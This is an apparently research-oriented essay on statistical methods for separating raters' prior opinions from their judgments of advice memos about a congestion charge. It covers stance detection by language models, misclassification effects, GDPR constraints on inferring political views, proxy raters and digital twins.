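A justice's overall record is also much easier to predict than a single vote. Segal and colleagues predicted that Ruth Bader Ginsburg would take the liberal side in about 61% of civil liberties cases. Even if that figure were right, someone who guessed "liberal" every time would be wrong in 39% of cases. Epstein and Mershon (1996), in an earlier article also called *Measuring Political Preferences*, advise researchers to use Segal–Cover scores only for overall voting on civil liberties. A rater's prior about one congestion charge is more like a single vote than an overall record, so the evaluator should expect much weaker predictions than a correlation of 0.80 suggests.

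### Ways to reduce circularity

The simplest precaution is to leave the rating under study out of the record used to infer a rater's opinions. Suppose raters differ in how favourably they treat memos that support the charge, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but their opinions have no effect on their ratings of memo X. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, as before. The evaluator scores each rater by the average of ten ratings, including the rating of X. Because chance variation in that rating also enters the average, X's rating appears to rise by 0.48 points for each point of the score. If the average includes 100 ratings, the false effect is only 0.07. Leaving X out removes the effect in both cases.

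This helps explain why experts on the Supreme Court worry less about the problem. Epstein and colleagues suggest that researchers who study votes on religion could recalculate the scores without the religion cases, but they also quote Martin and Quinn's view that this changes the scores too little to be worth the effort. That is plausible for justices with long voting records, but the advice does not apply to a rater with ten ratings.

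Leaving out one memo does not remove the agreement effect, or differences in sensitivity to quality, from the remaining ratings. To avoid these problems, the evaluator needs records other than ratings of advice, such as votes on policies or the rater's own writing, which a text classifier can score. Votes on policies depend on what people think of the policies, not on how generously they rate memos they agree with.

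Using only ratings on other topics partly solves this problem. It keeps past reactions to memos about cars from being treated as an opinion about cars, as long as viewpoints carry over from one topic to another. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this by learning raters' positions without any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine. They then fitted the positions of the notes on those two topics to half of the ratings and predicted the other half. They reported that one rater factor reduced the squared prediction error by 24% for COVID-19 and 16% for Ukraine, compared with a model that used only leniency and quality. Two factors reduced it by 50% and 46%.

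Those results are good, but they come from people who chose to rate notes, most of which concern politics. The survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed showed that views on different policies are less connected among the general public. With tailored advice, a prior inferred from respondents' answers on other issues in that survey would remove only about a sixth of the false lead.

The evaluator should also use only votes and ratings from before the rater saw the memo, because the memo may have influenced later ones.

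### New raters, short records and changed views

Someone who has just joined has no record from which to infer a prior. Community Notes estimates a factor only for people who have rated at least ten notes, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 28.9% of enrolled users had rated fewer. Dropping these people would leave a panel of unusually active raters, so an evaluator can instead assign them the average prior of similar people or ask them about their beliefs in a separate session.

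Short records cause a milder version of the same problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the penalty on factors pulls the estimates for people with few ratings towards zero, so the whole population seems to form one large group in the middle. Two separate political camps appeared only among people with at least 50 ratings. The errors would be harmless only if the estimates were the best predictions, and nothing guarantees that they are, because the designers choose the size of the penalty. The evaluator should check the estimates against raters whose priors are known.

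A rater may no longer hold the views that old records reflect. A model that lets positions change over time, such as Martin and Quinn's, can track such changes, but a change in the items can also look like a change in the rater. In an example from Bailey's *Bridge Ideal Points*, Martin–Quinn scores suggest that the Court moved dramatically to the right in the early 1970s. By Bailey's estimates, the Court moved right but remained fairly liberal, and it was voting on an unusually liberal set of cases.

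The items that raters judge can also change over time. Suppose a city first polls residents on mild traffic measures, with a cut-point of 0, and later on stricter ones, with a cut-point of 1. A resident at position 0 would vote yes on 50% of the first and 27% of the second. A model with a fixed cut-point would place that resident one unit lower in the second period, although the resident's views had not changed. Repeating a few of the original questions in later polls lets the evaluator distinguish a change in the questions from a change in residents' views.

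Ideal-point models also assume that support rises or falls steadily along the line. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) show how this assumption can fail in the US House of Representatives, where standard models placed Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, all outspoken left-wingers, on the conservative side of the Democratic caucus. People at the far end of the line sometimes vote no because a proposal does not go far enough, and the models treat this like a no vote from the opposite end. A resident who wants to ban cars from the centre might likewise vote against every modest restriction, and the model would place them with people who oppose all restrictions.

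## Inferring priors from what raters have written

Some raters have no voting record but have written about the question, perhaps in a reply to the council's consultation on the congestion charge or in an argument on social media. The evaluator can infer their priors from what they wrote, whereas Segal–Cover scores are based on what journalists wrote about a nominee.

*Stance detection* is the task of deciding whether a text is for a named target, against it, or neither. *Sentiment analysis* instead measures whether the tone is positive or negative. "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), has a negative tone but supports the policy. Similarly, a resident who calls it a disgrace that the council has delayed the charge again is angry because she wants the charge, but a sentiment score would count her as an opponent.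 Language models can make a milder version of this mistake. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), models with no training on the task treated sentiment in news articles as a stronger sign of ideology than human annotators did, though the effect was small.

### From text to a prior

For memos X and Y, the evaluator would take these steps:

1. Collect what each rater wrote before seeing the memo.
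2. Select the passages about the congestion charge. A keyword search is a start, but "charge" also finds posts about phone batteries, so someone has to filter the results.
3. Give a language model each passage, the target and a definition of each label. If the passage is a reply, include the messages before it, because "exactly" means nothing alone.
4. Combine the labels into one estimate per rater.
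5. Express that estimate as a probability that the rater supports the charge.

The last two steps can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the model labels 80% of passages correctly, whichever side the author is on. A supporter's passage is then four times as likely as an opponent's to be labeled "for". Since 65% of the panel support the charge, the odds that a given rater supports it are 65 to 35, or about 1.9 to 1. One "for" passage multiplies these odds by four, raising the probability that the rater supports the charge to 88%, while one "against" passage divides them by four, lowering it to 32%.

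Three "for" passages would give 99% only if the model's errors on them are unrelated, and often they won't be. If a writer is always ironic, the model may misread every passage, in which case three passages give the evaluator little more information than one.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested ways of combining the labels a model gives to a person's separate passages. They had GPT-4o guess whether 3,511 members of a debating website had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.65 on single arguments and about 0.75 per person when it used political writing. Counting only the labels it was most confident about usually worked best, followed by weighting labels by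 confidence and then a simple majority vote. Favoring confident labels would probably also help when inferring views on a congestion charge.

### Accuracy on single passages

In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on two datasets. VAST contains English texts on many topics, some of them absent from its training data. ZS-CSD contains Chinese conversations, and none of its test topics appear in its training data. One of the models, Jev, specialises in choosing from a fixed list of answers.

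| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| Jev | 78.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% |

Li and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the general-purpose models, so these figures may understate what those models can do. For a prior, a reversal that confuses "for" with "against" is much worse than a "neutral" label, which the evaluator can treat as missing information. GPT-5.6 got about 655 of the 2,584 conversations wrong, but only 35 of those errors were reversals. In the rest, it confused one of the sides with "neutral". Jev made 373 reversals.

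The wording of the target also affects the score. On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 had an F1 score of 78 out of 100 when the target was a noun phrase and 71 when it was a full claim. Evaluators usually need to use full claims, because a prior is about one specific proposal.

Systems built for a specific task can do better. In *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026), a competition on Arabic tweets, the best system was right 92% of the time about electric cars and a three-term school year, neither of which appeared in the training data. The best result on women driving was 86%, even though the training data included the related topic of women's empowerment. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that sarcasm and conditional support made those tweets harder to classify. Three older language models given only an instruction were right 62 to 70% of the time across the two tests.

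All of these figures depend on how openly people state their views. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) scored tweets by how much a reader has to infer, for example because the writer is ironic or never mentions the target. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, correctly labelled about 86% of a large group of fairly direct tweets but 38% of very indirect ones, for which it mostly answered "none". GPT-4o was better overall but answered "none" even more often on the hardest tweets. *SICI* also tested 15 techniques, including web retrieval and debates between models, and none reliably solved the problem. A model may therefore answer "none" for a resident who writes only about her asthma and the traffic outside her door, even though her view of the charge is easy to guess.

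### Accuracy about the person

These tests compare the model's label with a human annotator's reading of the same passage. An evaluator needs to know what the passage's author thinks, which may differ from the annotator's reading. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stance as generally a public statement and an attitude as a private evaluation.

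*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared stances judged from tweets with survey answers from the same people. Five of the researchers read 1,372 tweets by 1,129 Americans and judged each author's stance on Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks or vaccines. Leaving out people who were neutral in the survey, more than 90% of those who seemed to oppose masks, vaccines or lockdowns, or to support Trump, had said the same in the survey. But about 30% of those who seemed to support masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer, as had about 25% of those who seemed to oppose Trump. The sample was designed to include roughly equal numbers from each camp, so such mismatches would be less common in a population where most people support masks.

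A better language model would not remove these mismatches, since they appeared even when careful human readers judged the tweets. Timing explains some of them. Many of the vaccine tweets came from people who had just been vaccinated, and some of those people had said in an earlier survey that they were unlikely to be. But two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, whatever the interval, so changes of mind explain only some of the mismatches. The mismatches also all leaned towards the liberal side. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to express some views on Twitter, whose users lean left, than in a survey.

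Undecided people were the hardest to identify. In the surveys, 44% of people were neutral on vaccines and 37% on lockdowns, but the annotators almost never confidently identified an author as neutral. People seem to tweet once they have made up their minds. An evaluator who relies on raters' posts will therefore count some undecided raters as firm supporters or opponents. Using only posts from the past few months reduces the risk of inferring outdated views, but leaves fewer raters with any text.

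*Combining Survey and Social Media Data* (Hadler, Klösch and colleagues, 2022) found that survey answers matched tweets about COVID-19 measures in 34 of 42 comparisons (81%). This is encouraging, but the tweets came from only 20 people.

People also complain about things they support. A supporter of the congestion charge who only posts about the broken payment app would look like an opponent. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a GPT model read fans' comments about an event and predicted the score from 0 to 10 that each fan had given it. The best version was within one point for 69% of fans. All the capable models came within one point on 83 to 86% of clearly positive comments, but on only 42 to 44% of comments that mentioned something that had gone wrong. Joseph and colleagues had the same difficulty with parents who complained about home-schooling but may well have supported the lockdown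 that caused it.

### What wrong labels do to the correction

Suppose a classifier gives each rater a single label and is right about 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents. For every 100 raters, the result is:

| | Real supporters | Real opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporter | 52 | 7 | 59 |
| Labelled opponent | 13 | 28 | 41 |

The classifier labels 59% of raters as supporters, when 65% really are. Real supporters make up 88% of the raters it labels as supporters and 32% of the rest, so the two groups' average ratings of memo X differ by 0.88 − 0.32 = 0.56 points. The evaluator therefore estimates the agreement effect as 0.56 points, when it is really 1 point. Measured agreement averages 0.59 for X and 0.41 for Y, a difference of 0.18, so the correction removes only 0.56 × 0.18 = 0.10 points of the 0.30-point false gap and leaves 0.20.

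Wrong labels are worse than classical error that shrinks the agreement effect by the same amount. With classical error, the difference in measured agreement stays at 0.30, so the correction would remove 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.17 points and leave 0.13. With wrong labels, the larger camp loses more people than it gains, which moves the reported split towards 50–50 and shrinks the correction a second time.

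| Accuracy in each camp | Reported supporters | Estimated agreement effect | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 62% | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 59% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 56% | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Accurate probabilities avoid this problem. If the evaluator assigns 0.88 to labelled supporters and 0.32 to labelled opponents, instead of 1 and 0, the mistakes become Berkson error and the correction removes the whole gap between X and Y. But the probabilities depend on how often the classifier is wrong about this question and these raters, which the evaluator can learn only from a calibration sample. Like district averages, probabilities remove only part of the false lead that tailored advice creates.

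Errors that fall mainly on one camp can be even worse. If the classifier correctly labels 90% of opponents but 70% of supporters, it labels 49% of raters as supporters. The evaluator then concludes that slightly more raters agree with memo Y, and the correction widens the false gap from 0.30 to 0.31.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found similarly lopsided errors in three small open models. In a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but the models put the share at 28%, 44% and 44%, and overused the neutral label. Changing the instructions did not reliably help.

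Kotte also shows that checking a classifier by comparing its total with a poll can mislead, because opposite errors can cancel out. One of the models labelled 43% of another set of tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the right share, even though it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. In the running example, a classifier that mislabels 14% of supporters and 26% of opponents would give the correct total of 65% supporters, but the correction would still leave 0.12 points of the false gap.

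### Raters who have written nothing

Most people never write about most policies. In the surveys that Joseph and colleagues used, 14% of respondents gave a Twitter handle. Of the 15,160 valid handles, 52% had posted at least one tweet, 22% had posted about Trump and 9% about vaccines. These were among the most discussed subjects of 2020, so probably even fewer people would post about a congestion charge.

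People who write also hold different views from people who don't. Hadler and colleagues asked 2,560 people in Austria, Germany and Switzerland how much they supported COVID-19 measures, with 5 meaning full support.

| Group | People | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Whole survey | 2,560 | 3.09 |
| Had a Twitter account | 404 | 3.27 |
| Account was accessible to the researchers | 79 | 3.40 |
| Had tweeted about COVID-19 | 20 | 3.63 |

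The last group is tiny, but average support rises at every step.

Assuming that raters who have written about a topic are typical of all raters can do as much harm as making no correction. Suppose a fifth of the raters have written about the charge, and 80% of those support it. If the evaluator assumes that 80% of the other raters support it too, the correction subtracts 0.60 points instead of 0.30 and puts memo Y ahead by 0.30.

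Analysing only the raters who have written about the subject avoids that mistake, but it leaves only 200 of every 1,000 ratings, which raises the standard error of the memo comparison from about 0.06 to 0.13. These raters probably also care more about the subject. If agreement adds 1.5 points to their ratings but 1 point on average across the panel, applying the 1.5-point figure to everyone puts Y ahead by 0.15. The evaluator should treat the other raters' priors as missing rather than neutral, and estimate them another way.

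### Errors that differ by group or topic

A classifier may infer some people's views less accurately than others'. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested GPT-3.5 and four small open models. Whether a tweet was in African American English or standard American English made little difference to the results. The complexity of the writing mattered more. One model, Mistral, was up to 40 percentage points less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts than in others. If opponents of a congestion charge tend to write short, plain complaints while its supporters write in more complex, technical language, a similar error would mostly affect the opponents.

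A model's accuracy can also depend on the writer's political leaning. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave LLMs the Twitter handles of 1,384 survey participants and had the models guess four attributes of each person. Political orientation was the hardest to guess, and GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates. In a separate test with invented accounts, the models guessed political orientation even when Twitter had suspended the account and only a name and picture were visible. Evaluators should therefore remove names and pictures before classifying the text, and give the model only the passages about the target.

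The direction of the errors also varies by subject. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the models it tested tended to place texts about elections too far to the right. Most placed texts about race too far to the left, and none leaned clearly either way on abortion. An error rate measured on one policy may therefore be wrong for another.

### When the adviser and the classifier make the same mistakes

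Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, especially those from the same company's models. Choosing a classifier from another company helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across companies and even between language models and specialised models like Jev.

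When raters get memos at random, shared errors don't favour either memo, because the classifier reads the raters' old posts, not the advice. They matter when the adviser uses the same posts to tailor its advice. Suppose the panel is evenly split, agreeing with a memo raises its rating by 1 point, and the adviser and the evaluator use classifiers that make identical mistakes and are right about 80% of raters. The adviser sends 80% of raters the memo they agree with, so its average rating is 0.30 points higher than that of an equally good adviser who sends everyone the same memo. But the evaluator's classifier labels every reader of the tailored advice as agreeing with it, compared with half for the fixed memo. Even an evaluator who knows the true agreement effect would therefore subtract 0.50 points and wrongly put the tailored adviser 0.20 points behind.

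### Consent and data protection law

Reading raters' posts costs much less than surveying the raters. Li and colleagues paid $3.90 to classify all 3,006 VAST texts with GPT-5.6, or about a tenth of a cent per text. Consent is a bigger obstacle than cost, because people who posted about a congestion charge did not necessarily agree to let anyone compile a record of their politics.

Article 9(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special-category data, which include personal data that reveal political opinions, unless an exemption applies. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, warns that under recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, even seemingly ordinary data can fall under this ban. IAPP's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* reports one such ruling, in which the court applied Article 9 to data that disclosed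 sexual orientation only indirectly. A stance classifier is designed to reveal opinions, so an evaluator should assume that a list of inferred views on a congestion charge is special-category data.

Explicit consent is the clearest exemption. The GDPR also exempts data that people have manifestly made public, but this is a weaker basis for inferred opinions, because someone who complained online about parking has not published a view on the congestion charge. Alizadeh and colleagues add that the GDPR has strict rules on profiling, including a duty to inform people and a right to object.

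Asking raters just before the session for permission to analyse their posts about the congestion charge would draw attention to the topic, much as a direct question does. The evaluator can instead ask at recruitment and explain that researchers will infer views on a range of local policies. Many people will refuse. In the survey by Hadler and colleagues, only 119 of the 404 Twitter users gave an account name.

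Sharing raters' text can be unsafe even when they have consented to research. Joseph and colleagues labelled the tweets themselves because they doubted they could anonymise them well enough for paid annotators. Sending posts to an AI company raises the same concern. Running a small model on the evaluator's own computer avoids this, and such a model may be good enough. Li and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labelled examples, and it scored 79.3% on VAST, slightly above GPT-5.6, but only 61.0% on the Chinese conversations.

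The European Commission has proposed changing these rules in its Digital Omnibus package. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes an exception for sensitive data, including political views, that end up in AI training sets. This exception would be little help to an evaluator who infers opinions on purpose. Another provision would allow the deliberate use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but it is unclear whether that would cover bias in the people who rate them. The package would also recognise scientific research as a legitimate interest, but Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that this does not replace consent where the law requires it.

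The digital rights group EDRi argues in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposals would weaken protection for inferred as well as explicit sensitive data. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities called for a clearer scope for the first exception and strict limits on the second, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

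## Asking similar people instead

Many raters have no voting record and have written nothing about the congestion charge. But the evaluator may still know where they live, how they travel to work and which party they vote for, because recruitment panels keep such details. The evaluator can use those details to find similar people to serve as proxy raters.

For memos X and Y, the evaluator sorts the raters into groups, such as suburban drivers over 50, and recruits other people who fit each group. These proxies say whether they support the charge but don't rate a memo. The evaluator assigns each rater either one proxy's answer or the average for the rater's group. The raters are never asked about the charge, so that question can't affect their ratings. The proxies can answer in the same week that the raters rate the memos, so opinions have little time to shift, and nobody has to come back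 for a second session.

### Norming groups in reasoning research

Psychologists use a simple version of this method to study *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. A *norming group* rates how believable the conclusions are, and other people then judge the arguments.

Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, had 12 people rate 80 conclusions from 0 (totally unbelievable) to 10 (totally believable), then discarded the 16 with middling ratings. The remaining 64 were clearly believable or clearly unbelievable. Another 95 people, recruited online, then judged 16 arguments each. They had to assume that the premises were true and decide whether the conclusion followed. In half of the arguments, logic and belief conflicted. For example, one type of argument had a true conclusion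 that did not follow from the premises, such as "All dogs have legs. Labradors have legs. Therefore, Labradors are dogs."

Brisson and colleagues measured how a conclusion's believability affected participants' accuracy without asking any of them what they believed. With the simplest valid type of argument, participants were right 94% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 63% of the time when it was not. They were also less accurate on the other three types when logic and belief conflicted.

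*Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* used the same approach, with a norming group of 47 people for eight arguments. Such small groups are enough because people differ very little in how strongly they believe a given conclusion, even though belief varies a great deal from one conclusion to another. Almost everyone agrees that Labradors are dogs, for example. The norming group's average is therefore close to what any participant believes.

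A congestion charge, by contrast, is a single question on which people disagree. Brisson and colleagues would probably have discarded such an item because its average, 65% support, is middling. That average describes neither supporters nor opponents, so the evaluator needs proxies matched to the raters instead of one norming group for everybody.

Researchers can't always assume that people share the same beliefs, even for simple arguments. In *Differential roles of polar orbital prefrontal cortex and parietal lobes*, participants rated the conclusions after judging the arguments, and the researchers reclassified each argument according to each participant's rating.

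### How many proxies each group needs

Let r be the share of the variation in priors that lies between groups, with the rest lying between people in the same group. If overall support for the charge is 65% and r = 0.2, a rater has a 72% chance of supporting it when their proxy does, and still a 52% chance when their proxy opposes it.

The two sets of raters differ by only 0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20 in actual support, so their ratings of memo X differ by 0.20 points. If the evaluator treats the proxy's answer as the rater's own, they estimate an agreement effect of 0.20 instead of 1. The correction then removes 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 points of the false gap and leaves 0.24.

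Averaging several proxies helps because their individual opinions partly cancel out, leaving the view typical of the group. A rater and a proxy resemble each other only through their group, so the covariance between the rater's prior and the proxies' average is r times the variance of priors, however many proxies there are. The variance of the average is r + (1 − r)/n times the variance of priors, where n is the number of proxies. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the same formula as for averaging several questions, written in a different form:

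share of the agreement effect recovered = r / (r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.2 and twenty proxies, this is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.04) = 0.83, so the correction leaves 0.05 points of the gap. The table shows the remaining gap for other values.

| Proxies per group | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

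The evaluator can remove the rest of the gap by dividing the estimated agreement effect by the share recovered. This requires knowing r, which the evaluator can find without asking the raters anything, because r equals the correlation between the answers of two proxies from the same group.

This assumes that the proxies in each group hold the same views, on average, as the raters in it. People who agree to answer questions about traffic might be unusually keen on the charge, as might people who write about it. If 75% of the proxies support it when 65% of the raters do, the correction puts memo Y ahead by 0.20, even with the correct agreement effect. Recruiting more proxies in the same way would not help. The evaluator should recruit them from the same panel as the raters, with the same kind of invitation.

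### The loss of precision

As with district averages, the agreement effect is harder to estimate from group averages than from individual priors. Its standard error grows in proportion to 1/√r. With 1,000 ratings per memo, the standard error is 0.06 points using individual priors. Using accurate group averages raises it to 0.14 at r = 0.2 and 0.27 at r = 0.05. Getting back to 0.06 would take five times as many ratings at r = 0.2 and twenty times as many at r = 0.05.

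The comparison of memos is again affected less. The standard error of X's corrected lead rises from 0.06 to 0.07 at r = 0.2 and to 0.10 at r = 0.05.

Using few proxies also makes the estimate less precise, even when the evaluator divides by the share recovered. At r = 0.2, the standard error for the agreement effect is about 0.30 when each rater has a single proxy of their own, compared with 0.15 when each group has twenty proxies. Twenty proxies for each of 50 groups would be 1,000 people, which would cost about $3,000 at the roughly $3 per person that Rahman and colleagues paid for their screening survey.

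These figures assume many groups. If a group's twenty proxies happen to be unusually hostile to the charge, the error affects every rater in that group, and collecting more ratings from the group does not average it out. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* describes this problem in research on workers' health, where workers in a group often get the same estimated exposure. It finds that shared errors can substantially distort the estimated effect in a common survival model, and recommends measuring individuals where possible. An evaluator with only five or six groups should treat the standard errors above as too small.

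### When group membership affects ratings directly

The method also assumes that group membership affects ratings only through the prior. A group that rates every memo more generously causes no problem, as with lenient raters, but a group that favors a particular memo for reasons other than its prior is a bigger problem.

Suppose half the raters are graduates, and that 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates support the charge. Memo X is full of statistics and memo Y relies on anecdotes. Whatever they think of the charge, graduates rate X 0.1 points higher and Y 0.1 points lower than they otherwise would. X now leads by 0.40 points on average, of which 0.30 comes from agreement and 0.10 from a real preference for X's style of argument.

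Among readers of X, graduates score the memo 0.4 points higher than the others, although their support for the charge is only 0.3 higher. The evaluator therefore estimates an agreement effect of 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. The correction removes 1.33 × 0.30 = 0.40 points, X's whole lead, including the part it deserved.

The error is much larger when groups barely differ in their priors. If support were 68% among graduates and 62% among the rest, the same difference in taste would produce an estimate of 2.67 points, and the correction would put memo Y ahead by 0.40. Matching proxies on weakly relevant traits can therefore be worse than making no correction, even with enough proxies to measure every group's average accurately.

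One check is to group the same raters in two ways, such as by district and by education. If the two estimates of the agreement effect differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the groupings probably affects ratings directly. The evaluator can also isolate differences in taste by having the raters score memos in similar styles on a question where the groups hold the same views.

### How much traits explain

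Whether proxies are practical depends on r, and for most traits it is small. Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, measured it for 76 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes. They first calculated the chance that two random people would answer a question differently, then the same chance for two people from the same group. Their measure is

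share between groups = 1 − (disagreement within groups / disagreement overall)

For a yes-or-no question, this equals r. Suppose support for the charge is 80% in the city centre and 50% in the suburbs. Two random residents then disagree 45.5% of the time, and two residents of the same district disagree 41% of the time, so r is 0.10.

Writing in ProMarket, Desmet and Wacziarg report that from 1972 to 2016 gender accounted for an average of 0.6% of the variation, race and the urban–rural divide for 1.1% each, party for 1.4% and education for 2.4%. These averages cover questions on religion, marriage and many other subjects as well as policy, and the party divide had grown sharply by the end of the period. Even so, they are far below 20%. At r = 0.014, the evaluator would need about 350 proxies for each party group to recover 0.83 of the agreement effect. An ordinary opinion poll could supply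 them, but the standard error of the agreement effect would still be about half a point.

Combining traits helps somewhat. Wang (2026, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*) used five demographic variables to predict people's answers to 42 questions in the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. The median correlation between predictions and answers within a country was 0.21. A correlation of that size means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in answers.

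Political outlook is a better predictor. In the survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, ideology explained 14% of the variation, or 24% when they allowed for a second ideological dimension. However, their estimates of ideology used answers to many policy questions, and a party label on file is a cruder measure. An r of 0.2 is therefore optimistic for members of the public when the evaluator knows only their demographics and party.

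This estimate may be too pessimistic for a panel of policy professionals. Lauderdale and colleagues found that ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among state legislators and 15% among ordinary citizens on questions that both groups answered. At r = 0.55, five proxies would recover 86% of the agreement effect.

How well proxies work also depends on the topic. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models given people's background predicted answers best on subjects closely tied to party, such as which party is more competent. They did worse on questions of personal judgement, including whether a country needs a strong leader. Proxies would therefore work better for a congestion charge if opinion on it split along party lines than if each party were divided. I also expect that whether someone drives to work would predict their view of the charge better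 than their age or education.

### Language models in place of proxies

The evaluator can describe each rater to a language model and have it predict that person's answer, instead of recruiting people. Researchers call this *silicon sampling*. It is cheap, and the model can predict answers to questions that no survey has included.

The simplest version uses only demographics and party. Wang tested it with two small open models and profiles of up to 20 traits. Within countries, the median correlation between the models' answers and those of the real people was at most 0.028. The five-variable regression did far better, at 0.21. Labelling the ends of the answer scale in words raised the correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on a subset of questions, so some of the failure came from the models using the scale incorrectly.

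Asking one model the same question repeatedly does not provide many distinct proxies. In Wang's test, 95% of the variation that a model produced within a country was random variation between runs. Averaging many runs would remove that noise, but very little information about individuals would remain.

Larger models have a different problem, which is that they exaggerate the differences between parties. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared three models with real respondents in three American surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans was too wide by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, exaggerated it most.

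Such stereotyping does not make r larger, because r depends on real people's priors, which the model does not change. It only makes the predictions badly calibrated. If the evaluator assigns each rater the average simulated answer for their party, a gap 2.2 times too wide shrinks the estimated agreement effect from 1 point to 1/2.2 = 0.45 points.

Bang and colleagues reduce the stereotyping by giving each simulated person stable views that depart from the party line. This makes the simulated public more realistic as a whole. But the method draws these departures at random, without using the real person's answers, so a simulated Democrat who dislikes climate policy need not correspond to a rater who does, and the departures only add noise to estimates of individual priors. The method also adjusts the simulated answers to match poll results for each party, which is more useful. But an evaluator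 who has those poll results can assign them to raters directly, without a language model.

### Interview-based agents and digital twins

A *digital twin* is a language model prompted with a particular person's answers or interview. It uses information from the rater, so it is not quite a proxy, but its error works the same way.

Much of the early enthusiasm came from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in which Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered the General Social Survey as that person. The paper's original version reported that the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

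A revised version of the paper, which uses a newer model, shows that much of such a score requires no knowledge of the individual. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everybody was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the rate at which people matched themselves. Using demographics raised accuracy only to 60.4%, interviews to 69.4%, and interviews combined with survey answers to 72.8%.

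*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about personality questionnaires, where models often had a low average error while staying close to the population's typical answers. A prediction that is the same for everyone can be fairly accurate and still have an r of zero.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore also measured how well twins distinguish one person from another. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was 0.197, against 0.145 for a model given only demographics. Correlations were lower on political outcomes. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much, and the best setup reached 0.232.

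| Source | Information used | Correlation with real answers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Demographics, regression | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Wang | Demographics, small language models | 0.03 or less | under 0.001 |
| Peng and colleagues | Demographics, GPT-4.1 | 0.145 | 0.02 |
| Peng and colleagues | Over 500 answers, GPT-4.1 | 0.197 | 0.04 |
| Park and colleagues | Interview and survey, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

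The last figure, for questions with ordered answers, estimates the correlation between underlying opinions, which is usually higher than the correlation between recorded answers. That explains only part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' result. Their twins drew mainly on personality, cognitive and economic tests, and had to respond to new studies. Park and colleagues' twins had the person's answers to other questions from the same social survey, and the person had directly stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview. Twins seem to predict an opinion well when they have closely related opinions to work from. An evaluator with only general information about the raters should expect an r nearer 0.04 than 0.41.

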